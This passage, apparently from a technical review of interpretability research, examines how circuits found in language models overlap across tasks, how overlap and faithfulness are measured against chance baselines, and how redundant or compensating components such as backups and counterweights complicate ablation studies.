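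Failures on other tasks are harder to interpret because of how Mondorf and colleagues ablated neurons. When they tested the reverse circuit on copying, they fixed each ablated neuron at its average value on reversing inputs. These averages may still encode that the operation is "reverse", because every input used to compute them had that operation. The circuit might then fail to copy because of these fixed values, even if it contains neurons that could do the copying. Mondorf and colleagues note that a circuit's behaviour depends on what it leaves out as well as what it includes.

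The results also depend on how success is measured. They also compared the circuits' output probabilities with the full model's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task. But copying and swapping give the same symbols everywhere except at the two ends of the string, and at the positions where the right answers differ, the circuit scored only 0.01 because it was still copying. A high score for cross-task faithfulness can just mean that two tasks often have the same answer.

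Finally, Mondorf and colleagues combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. On the "echo" task, the repeat circuit was correct 6% of the time and the reverse circuit never was, but the two combined were correct 78% of the time. On "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end, the swap circuit scored 7% and the reverse circuit 0%, but their combination scored 33%. They take these results as a sign that the network is somewhat modular.

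Repeat and reverse might combine into echo because repeating requires the model to continue after the end of the string, and reversing requires it to start with the last symbol. A simpler explanation is that adding neurons to any circuit makes it more like the full model, which can already echo. To decide between these explanations, we could add the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit and see whether it learns to echo equally well. The combination also reversed only 10% of strings correctly, although it contained the entire reverse circuit, which reversed 96% on its own. This may be because the neurons outside the combination kept their average values from repeating. Circuits found in this way don't behave like independent modules that keep their functions when we join them.

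### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle made a much broader comparison in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Neuroscientists have argued that the human brain has a language network that handles many aspects of language but not reasoning or general knowledge. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five language models with two to eight billion weights. They used five "formal" tasks, which test whether the model gets the form of language right, and five "functional" tasks, which use language for something else:

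- The formal tasks were making verbs agree with their subjects, choosing "he" or "she", choosing "never" or "ever", naming the category that something belongs to, and forming plurals of made-up words.
- The functional tasks were indirect object identification, coloured objects, remembering which box holds an object, completing a range of years, and naming capitals.

They treated a circuit as a set of connections between heads and whole MLP blocks. To score the connections, they used a more accurate form of attribution patching that takes gradients at several points between two prompts. They then kept the smallest number of top-scoring connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The formula for faithfulness is

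F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's score on the task, m_∅ is its score when all its activity comes from a corrupted prompt, and m_C is its score when only the connections outside the circuit carry activity from the corrupted prompt. For verb agreement, the normal prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet". The score is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular verb. If m is 0.8, m_∅ is −0.8 and m_C is 0.4, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.4 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.75. They measured cross-task faithfulness by testing one task's circuit with another task's prompts and score.

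The medians over pairs of tasks were as follows:

| Pair of tasks | Jaccard overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlap between formal tasks was barely higher than between formal and functional ones, so it doesn't reveal a common language network. A few related tasks overlapped more. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43. Indirect object identification, coloured objects and tracking the contents of boxes had an average overlap of 0.27, which supports the similarity Merullo and colleagues found between the first two.

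Even the low values are well above what we'd expect from random circuits. The circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of the model's connections on average, and two random circuits with 2% each would have an overlap of about 0.01. But differences in size also limit the overlap: the verb-agreement circuit was so much smaller than the coloured-objects circuit that their Jaccard overlap would have been only about 0.24 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Hanna and colleagues therefore checked how much of each circuit the others contained, and found that the functional circuits did not generally contain the formal ones.

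Every circuit included every MLP block. Nearly all the connections common to all the circuits ran between MLP blocks, throughout the model's layers. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". It may be a general mechanism that every task needs, but an MLP block is also large enough to do unrelated things for different tasks. Excluding the backbone connections lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so most pairs of circuits also share other connections.

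### How low overlap and cross-task faithfulness fit together

Cross-task faithfulness separates the two kinds of tasks better than overlap does. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks ended up in one group, apart from the functional tasks. The separation was clearer when they treated whole heads and blocks, or single neurons, as the parts of a circuit, although overlap still showed no formal group. (Work from 2026 examines the effect of part size more systematically.)

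These results are compatible because overlap counts every connection equally, while faithfulness depends on how much each connection matters. For example, if two tasks have circuits of ten connections each and share two of them, their Jaccard overlap is 2/18, or 0.11. Assuming that contributions add, the first circuit's cross-task faithfulness is 0.6 if the shared connections provide 60% of the second task's performance, but 0.1 if they provide only 10%, with the same overlap. Formal tasks could therefore share a few influential connections while most of the connections in their circuits differ.

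Contributions don't always add in a real model, so the relationship between overlap and faithfulness is less simple. A single missing connection can make the rest of a path useless, which would give low faithfulness despite high overlap. Hanna and colleagues also note that some connections work against the right answer. A circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves these out, which isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. They still argue that cross-task faithfulness is a useful measure of similarity between mechanisms because it accounts for the importance of connections.

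The version of *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* published in *Computational Linguistics* (2026) concludes that formal tasks seem to share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them. This is reasonable if "shared" means that formal circuits share more of their influential connections with one another than with functional circuits. But in the main experiment, the median formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, far from what we would expect of a single grammar unit that any formal task could use.

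### The same head with different outputs

Overlap and cross-task faithfulness don't directly test whether a shared component does the same thing in both tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, examined the outputs of individual attention heads. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 17 simple tasks, such as naming a capital or giving the opposite of a word. They prompted the model for each task both with instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") and with examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"), because a model can also use different circuits for different prompts of the same task.

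One study translated each head's output into the words whose scores it would raise if it went straight to the model's final step. For the capital of Japan, some heads produced words that described the task, such as "cities", instead of the answer. The study called these lexical task heads. A head qualified if, for at least 10% of the prompts in one style (instructions or examples), at least one of its top ten words was on a list of descriptions of the task. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for both styles.

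The 73% figure combines evidence about parts and operations, because a head counts as shared only if it writes words describing the task in both prompting styles. However, it covers only heads chosen for this kind of output, so it doesn't mean that the two styles share three quarters of their circuits. Earlier work on function vectors, another way that models represent tasks, found mostly different heads for instructions and examples.

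To test whether the outputs are interchangeable, the researchers recorded the heads' average outputs for one task and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which the model had answered incorrectly. Once scaled up, outputs from instructions improved accuracy about as much as outputs from examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks might share some of the heads. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so these heads are often only part of the mechanism.

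Yang, Li and colleagues warn that a head can belong to the circuits for several tasks but produce different outputs for each. Shared components are therefore not enough to establish a shared operation. For example, head 25 in layer 16 writes words such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital, in both prompting styles, but writes "companies" when the task is to name the company that makes a product.

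A head can give different outputs while performing the same operation. For example, a mover head gives different outputs when it copies "Matthew" and "blue", but we can describe both cases with one rule, which is to raise the score of the attended word. Perhaps head 25 also follows one rule, such as writing the category that the answer should belong to. To test this, we would have to use that rule to predict the head's output on new tasks from its input. If the rule failed and we needed a separate one for each task, it would make more sense to say that the head contains several functional units.

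### A common division of labour

Circuits with few parts in common can also perform operations that look similar. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how training a model to follow instructions changes it. The study compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one before this training and one after, on six kinds of instruction, including writing without commas, adding a title and answering in English capital letters.

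Activation patching can identify a part that passes on an important signal without having produced it. To find where the signal comes from, they replaced the weights of one head or neuron in the untrained version with its weights in the trained version, and kept the input the same. They then measured how much closer the model's internal state moved to the direction associated with following that instruction:

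restored share = (similarity after replacement − original similarity) / (trained model's similarity − original similarity)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the original model, 0.7 in the trained model and 0.3 after the replacement, that part restores 20% of the difference. They used gradients to shortlist neurons, much as in attribution patching.

In the case Sun and colleagues studied in most detail, an instruction to write in English capitals, activation patching mostly identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in earlier layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons produce the signal to follow the instruction, heads in the middle layers collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into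 text.

The model divided the work between its components in broadly the same way for all six instructions, but the most important heads and neurons overlapped little between instructions. To test whether the neurons were interchangeable, Sun and colleagues restored the weights of the 2,000 most important early neurons for one instruction and tested the model on all six. This usually helped most with the instruction used to select the neurons, and helped somewhat with others. The tasks therefore seem to share some parts or functions, but not a single set of neurons for following instructions.

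The three stages are described so broadly that they may not be shared operations. Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions in the text, so we expect them to pass on signals in almost any task. Two circuits could both have these three stages even if their heads and neurons computed quite different things.

The low overlap may also understate how many parts the tasks share, because weight patching detects only the parts that training changed. If the original model already had a mechanism that all six instructions use, and training left its weights unchanged, replacing them would have no effect and the method would miss the mechanism.

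## How the answer depends on the size of the parts examined

Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included every MLP block, but different tasks may use different neurons inside those blocks. Suppose two tasks rely on the same ten blocks but share no neurons within them. Their overlap is 1 if we count blocks and 0 if we count neurons. Ablating the blocks would harm both tasks, while ablating one task's neurons would harm only that task.

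Li and Subramani compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (block-level circuits) with circuits made of individual MLP neurons (neuron-level circuits). They tested five models on six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification (the names task), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

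### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Most circuit studies average a part's importance over many prompts. Li and Subramani instead found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and then combined them:

1. Score every part on example i and keep the top 10%. These parts form the per-example circuit Cᵢ.
2. Keep the parts that appear in at least half of the per-example circuits. These form the consensus circuit S.

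A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of one task. The measure of this is

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where |·| is the number of parts in a set. If each example's circuit has 24 parts and 21 of them belong to S, reuse is 87.5%. (This is reuse across examples of one task, whereas elsewhere the word means that one part serves several functions.)

To test whether the consensus circuit matters, they set its activity to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so they compared the result with that of a capacity-matched control, a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of parts and the same mix of heads and blocks.

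necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

Finally, the specificity gap shows whether a task depends on its own circuit more than on the circuits of other tasks:

specificity gap for task A = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

For example, suppose a model gets 90% of a task right when intact, 72% without the control set and 27% without the task's circuit. The necessity is (72 − 27)/90 = 0.5. Removing the task's own circuit lowers accuracy by 63 points. If removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 60 points on average, the specificity gap is only 3 points, so the circuit is important to this task, but barely more so than the other circuits are.

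Li and Subramani scored the parts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is the more accurate form of attribution patching that Hanna and colleagues used. RelP also multiplies a change in activity by a gradient, but it holds some quantities, such as the attention weights, fixed when it computes the gradient.

| Measure | Block-level, EAP-IG | Block-level, RelP | Neuron-level, EAP-IG | Neuron-level, RelP |
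|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Block-level circuits were consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true of neuron-level circuits. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activity with its average instead of zero. The RelP block-level gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points. The other three models had gaps close to zero.

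### What follows from the size of the blocks alone

Some of the contrast would appear whatever the models were doing. If we picked 10% of the parts at random for each example, each part would appear in about a tenth of the circuits, so none would reach the threshold of one half and reuse would be zero. Neuron-level reuse of 3.9% is low, but higher than random selection would produce.

The same calculation fails for blocks because EAP-IG selects a much larger share of MLP blocks than of heads. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and on the names task a typical per-example circuit contained 22 blocks and two heads. If EAP-IG chose 22 blocks at random for each example, each block would appear in about 85% of the circuits, all 26 would enter the consensus circuit, and reuse would be 22/24, or 92%. The measured reuse for this model, 91% to 100%, is therefore weak evidence that particular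 blocks recur.

The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 attention heads, is better. If the same number of heads were chosen at random for each example, any given head would appear in less than a tenth of the examples. Yet between 29 and 46 heads, depending on the task, appeared in at least half of them.

For all six tasks in all five models, the EAP-IG consensus circuit contained more than half of the model's MLP blocks, so any control set drawn from outside the circuit must have fewer blocks than the circuit does. A block usually does far more computation than a head, so the necessity of 0.56 is probably too high.

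A specificity gap near zero is also unsurprising when an ablation removes 22 of 26 MLP blocks, which would ruin almost any task. The average neuron-level circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained less than 1% of the MLP neurons, so the two kinds of circuit differ in how much of the model they contain as well as in the size of their parts. The amount affects the gap, which fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points for EAP-IG neuron-level circuits when Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%. When they kept only the top 1% of heads and blocks, the circuit for addition was specific in most models. Whole blocks seem too large to isolate most tasks, but we can't attribute the entire difference in specificity to the size of the parts.

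High consistency doesn't show that a model has a working mechanism for a task. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B through training and found that block-level reuse was highest near the start, when the model's accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance.

### The parts that all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG consensus circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The circuit for addition contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. If the MLP blocks in the other five circuits had been chosen at random, about three would have appeared in all six circuits, so 14 is well above chance.

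The other three shared parts were attention heads. One sent most of its attention to the marker that opens the text, which is common in heads that have little information to move. Another attended to the content each task was about, with 34% of its attention going to the digits in the addition task, 47% to the truth values in the logic task and 47% to the names in the names task. The third divided its attention between the opening marker and the body of the prompt, and favoured the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

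The second head looks like part c in the four-part example, if c is taken to do the same job for every task. But attention weights show only where a head reads from, and Yang, Li and colleagues found that a head can write different things for different tasks. Li and Subramani didn't examine what the 14 MLP blocks do, so these are as hard to interpret as the "MLP backbone" that Hanna and colleagues found.

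Removing the shared parts from a task's circuit doesn't reliably leave a functional unit specific to that task. Li and Subramani tested this with a stricter consensus circuit, which kept only the parts found in every example. For each pair of tasks, they separately ablated the parts in both circuits and the parts in only one. The approach worked for addition, where the parts outside the shared core accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the parts exclusive to a task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

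### Why few neurons recur

Low consistency might mean that a model has no single mechanism for a task, or only that we have grouped dissimilar examples together. Each science question is about a different fact, and we expect different facts to involve different neurons.

The answer also depends on the wording of the prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit of connections for each of 1,000 examples of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Averaging over all the templates would give one circuit for what may be two mechanisms, or one mechanism with two routes into it.

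Li and Subramani found a related problem on the names task. They built circuits in Gemma 2 2B from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are learned directions in a layer's activity. They ablated the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, and the model still got every name right. When they ablated the top 10% of features for each example, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the template, while the features that select the name change from example to example. The second ablation removed many more features, about 1,000 to 3,000 per example, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that a consensus circuit can consist of features the prompts share and omit the ones that produce the answer.

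On most other measures, features behaved much like neurons:

| Circuits in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Average reuse across examples | Average specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. Feature circuits were also about ten times smaller than neuron circuits. A dictionary four times as large didn't raise reuse on the three tasks tested. The autoencoders missed 6% to 53% of the variance in activity, depending on the layer, and Li and Subramani left this part intact during the ablations. A mechanism that the features represent badly could therefore survive them.

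Measurement noise may also explain some of the inconsistency. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that importance scores vary between inputs even when researchers measure them by exact interventions, and that a cut-off can turn small differences in scores into different circuits. In these models, the top 10% of neurons comprises 23,000 to 35,000 per example. Many of those near the cut-off may hardly matter, but the reuse measure counts each of them as much as the most important neuron. The same paper suggests weighting parts by importance, which might reveal a stable core inside a changing circuit.

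### Neurons for four domains of thought

Separating tasks into groups may be easier than finding a unit for each task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) grouped tasks by domains that different networks in the human brain support: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds. They asked whether tasks from the same domain also share neurons in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

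The study used 46 tasks, each made of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each task, it scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching at the last position before the answer, summed each neuron's scores over all the task's examples, and kept the top 0.1%. This gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

They then ablated the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on another. To ablate a neuron, they replaced its activity with its value on the second task's alternative prompt, so a neuron that distinguishes 86 + 15 from 86 + 16 would carry information about the wrong sum.

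| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
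| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

All six models showed the same pattern, and a clustering algorithm given only the Jaccard overlaps largely recovered the four domains. Language neurons were the most selective; removing them hardly affected reasoning. The difference in ablation effects for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

Formal reasoning supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs, so it weighs heavily in the overall averages. Some of its tasks are near duplicates, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain drop would be about 19 points instead of 25.9.

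The drops also depend on the type of ablation. Feeding the model information from a prompt with a different answer misleads it, whereas setting a neuron to zero only removes that neuron's contribution. In Qwen2.5-32B, switching to zero ablation shrank the drop that formal-reasoning neurons caused on other formal tasks from 32.9 points to 6.2, and the drop that social neurons caused on other social tasks from 5.6 to 1.5. Both were still larger than the drops on other domains, which were below one point. This suggests that the neurons are specific to their domain, but that the model keeps most of its performance without any one task's set of them.

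### Two controls for the content of the prompts

Tasks in one domain often use similar words, so the same neurons might respond to the topic without contributing to reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which handles the language tasks but fails most of the reasoning tasks. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between them, but without the language tasks the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. The ratios in the six large models ranged from 3.5 to 5.9. GPT-2 can represent at least some of the difference between words about objects and words about feelings, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the result.

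GPT-2 Small is an imperfect control. It is several hundred times smaller than most of the other models, and the overlaps are noisy because 0.1% of its neurons is only 37. It also tended to rank the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair, so there was little correct behaviour to explain with the scores. A large model from early in training would be a closer match.

Second, they tried to recover the four domains from the similarity between prompts. They scored each attempt with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the domains and about 0 for chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of similarity in meaning, which compares representations of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and one that compares vocabulary scored 0.12. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure in turn, although the effect was much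 smaller when they controlled for sentence representations than for the other measures.

These controls make it unlikely that vocabulary explains everything, but they don't fully separate the effect of a domain from the effect of its prompt format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third case. Wu and colleagues found that circuits can vary with the template even within one task, so it would help to test each domain with several templates and to compare tasks from different domains that share a template.

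### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 3.0% between domains looks small, and Han and colleagues describe the sets as largely distinct. To see whether it really is small, we can calculate the overlap of random sets. If two sets each contain a fraction p of N parts, chosen independently, they share p²N parts on average. Together they contain 2pN − p²N parts, so the expected Jaccard overlap is approximately

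p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p/(2 − p)

For p = 0.1%, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.05%. The overlap between domains is about 60 times that, so tasks in different domains are far from independent. In a model with two million neurons, each task would have a set of 2,000. Two random sets would share about two neurons, two tasks from different domains would share about 117, and two from the same domain would share about 460, which is still less than a quarter of each set.

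Comparing the overlaps at different cut-offs with chance gives a fuller picture:

| Share of neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Among the top 5% of neurons, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap between domains. Someone who started with that cut-off might have emphasised how much the domains share. The separation is clearest among the few neurons with the highest scores.

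The simple formula assumes that a task's neurons are equally likely to be anywhere in the model. But the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and later layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. A fairer baseline keeps the number of neurons each task has in each layer and randomises only which ones they are. If tasks A and B have n_A and n_B neurons in a layer of size N, they share n_A × n_B / N neurons in that layer on average. Adding these averages over all layers gives the total overlap expected by chance.

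Suppose the model with two million neurons has 80 layers of 25,000, and both tasks have their 2,000 neurons spread evenly over the same 20 layers. By chance, the tasks would share an average of 100 × 100 / 25,000 = 0.4 neurons per layer, or 8 in total, for an overlap of 0.2%. To share 117 neurons this way, both tasks would need nearly all their neurons in one or two layers. Concentration in the same layers therefore can't explain most of the overlap between domains. It could still affect comparisons between domains, because language tasks also have important neurons in early layers, where the other domains don't, which leaves fewer opportunities for language to overlap with them.

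A baseline matched by layer would still not show what the extra shared neurons do. Some may perform an operation that every task needs, such as preparing an answer at the last position. Others may score highly only because they are very active on all kinds of text. A stricter baseline would match neurons by typical activity as well as by layer.

The baseline for overlap between block-level circuits should account for the type of part. Two random 10% samples of all the parts would have an overlap of about 0.05. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of about 0.35. Random circuits with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks would have an overlap of about 0.16, so the mix of parts could explain roughly half of the observed overlap. In the two Gemma models, the observed overlap was about 0.8, and random circuits with the same mix would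 have an overlap of about 0.7. The Gemma circuits look almost identical across tasks mostly because they all contain nearly every MLP block.

### Task and domain

The two studies broadly agree at the level of neurons. Li and Subramani found little overlap between most tasks (0.19 or less), but more between the two sets of science questions (0.35 to 0.56). Han and colleagues also found more overlap between related tasks. Both studies found that ablating neurons can harm some tasks much more than others.

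But the two studies use different standards of specificity. Li and Subramani compare a task's own circuit with the circuits of other tasks. Han and colleagues never test a task on its own neurons. They count it as a success when one task's neurons matter to other tasks in the same domain, a result that counts against specificity by Li and Subramani's standard. An average drop of 25.9 points is good evidence that tasks within a domain share something, but it doesn't show whether the domain is one functional unit or a collection of smaller ones that several of its tasks use.

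The result also depends on how they combine examples. Suppose that, across 100 examples, neuron X scores 10 on one and 0 on the rest, while neuron Y scores 0.09 on all of them. Han and colleagues add up the scores, so X (10) ranks above Y (9). Li and Subramani would exclude X from the consensus circuit because it matters to only one example, and would include Y if 0.09 puts it in the top 10% in at least half of the examples. The neurons that separate the domains may therefore be ones that recur across examples, or ones that each matter a great deal to only a few examples.

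The results for small models also may not carry over to large ones. Li and Subramani studied models with at most about four billion weights, and suggest that larger models might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific. We could test this by measuring reuse across single examples in the models that Han and colleagues used.

### When two methods find different circuits

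Any claim about shared parts also depends on how researchers choose the parts. In Li and Subramani's experiments, changing the method altered the block-level circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same model and task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23 at the block level and 0.16 at the neuron level, while EAP-IG's block-level circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

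The circuits differ partly because the methods tend to select different kinds of parts. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit consisted of 24 MLP blocks, while the RelP circuit had about 11 blocks and seven heads. Even if all 11 blocks were in both circuits, the circuits would share only 11 of the 31 parts found in at least one of them, an overlap of 0.35. The methods also rank individual parts differently. The rank correlation between their scores on the same example averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

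Two methods can find different circuits without either being wrong. If a model can do a task in several ways, both circuits might work, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. But a high overlap between tasks may also reflect a method's bias toward certain parts, and a low overlap may reflect arbitrary choices between interchangeable parts.

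An overlap figure therefore depends on the model, the method, the cut-off and the size of the parts examined. Merullo and colleagues found 78% of heads in both of their circuits, and Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.11 for connections, but this difference doesn't show that one pair of tasks shares more of its mechanism than another. Comparisons within one method are safer because both circuits have the same biases. The contrast between blocks and neurons appeared with both EAP-IG and RelP, which makes it more credible than any individual overlap.

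## When different circuits carry the same function

When the circuits found for two tasks differ, the tasks may need different computations. Alternatively, the model may have several ways to do the same computation, and the search may have found a different one for each task. To tell these cases apart, we have to know how redundant the model is, and ablating one part at a time is a poor way to measure redundancy.

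### Two parts that cover for each other

Suppose a network gets a task right when its output is 1, and its output is the sum of three parts, A + B + N. Part A outputs 1. Part B computes ReLU(1 − A), so it supplies any amount by which A falls short of 1. Part N outputs 0 on every input.

| Parts removed | A writes | B writes | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
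| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and N | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we ablate one part at a time, all three score zero, and the circuit for the task is empty even though the network performs it perfectly. Only the joint ablation reveals the unit {A, B}. We can express this as an interaction:

interaction(A, B) = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B) = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1

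The interaction between A and N is 0. But in the intact network, B and N look the same, because both write 0 and a small increase in either would change the output equally. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have identical activity, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model.

Testing every pair of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads would take 10,296 joint ablations, and testing every group of three would take 487,344. Gong and colleagues avoid this by starting from a set S that researchers already know to matter. They then measure each remaining part u twice:

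growth(u) = effect of removing u once S is gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

With S = {A}, the growth is 1 for B and 0 for N.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the names task in GPT-2 Small. Removing the three main name-mover heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. When heads were ranked by how much their effects grew after the three name movers were removed, a known backup came above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when ranked by single ablations. The figure fell to 40% when the three heads removed were others that disturbed the model about as much, so the ranking doesn't just pick out heads that react to any damage.

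The method needs a suitable S to start from, and it can miss a backup that has its own backup. If either B or a third part, B′, could replace A, both would still look dispensable after we removed A, because each could compensate for the loss of the other.

### Backups and counterweights

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that when one whole attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't the only source of redundancy. The paper also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's most likely next word. This suggests another reason why ablations do less harm than expected. A component that lowers the leading answer's score may lower it less when that answer is weaker.

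Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of release explains self-repair in general. They vary the strength λ of a part's signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. They propose that the contribution of a later part r follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what r contributes from other sources, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. They call r a counterweight if γ is negative. The formula covers two cases that we should treat differently when looking for functional units:

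- If own = 0 and γ = −0.5, r contributes −0.5 normally and 0 once the signal is gone. If the removed part contributed 1, the output falls from 0.5 to 0. Half of the removed contribution seems to have been repaired, but r never carried the answer.
- If own = 1 and γ = −1, r contributes 0 normally and 1 once the signal is gone. This is part B in the example, which can supply the answer by itself.

Removing both parts can do more damage than the sum of the single losses, whether r is a backup or a counterweight. With a pure counterweight, removing the main part lowers performance by 0.5, removing r raises it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 0.5. The single losses sum to zero, so the interaction is 0.5. To identify a backup, we have to check that removing r does further harm after the main part is gone.

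Ahmad and colleagues tested the formula in four models, each with seven to nine billion weights, on the task of classifying statements as true or false. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). In GPT-2 Small's names circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the formula.

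The straight lines are evidence against a backup that stays off until the main part fails, but they don't rule out redundancy, since B follows a straight line too. A single explanation for self-repair also seems premature, because three of the ten heads didn't fit and the 81 directions were chosen for writing words related to truth or falsity.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates three sources of compensation after heads are removed: the release of heads that suppress copying, the response of the other components, and the model's final rescaling step. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 points of compensation in the answer's score. When twenty or more were removed, they supplied at least twice as much as the released heads. Release from copy suppression is therefore only part of the effect, although the other components' responses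 might also be linear.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Redundancy also affects circuit searches that aren't designed to study it. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task the same and varying only how common the words were. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in a control condition where common words appeared more often, as in ordinary text.

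They used ACDC, a search method that goes through the connections between heads and MLP blocks one at a time. It replaces each connection's activity with that from a scrambled prompt, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. In the two-part example, a search like this would delete whichever of A and B it tried first, because the other could take over, and would then have to keep the remaining one. Two searches could therefore return {A} and {B}, which have no parts in common.

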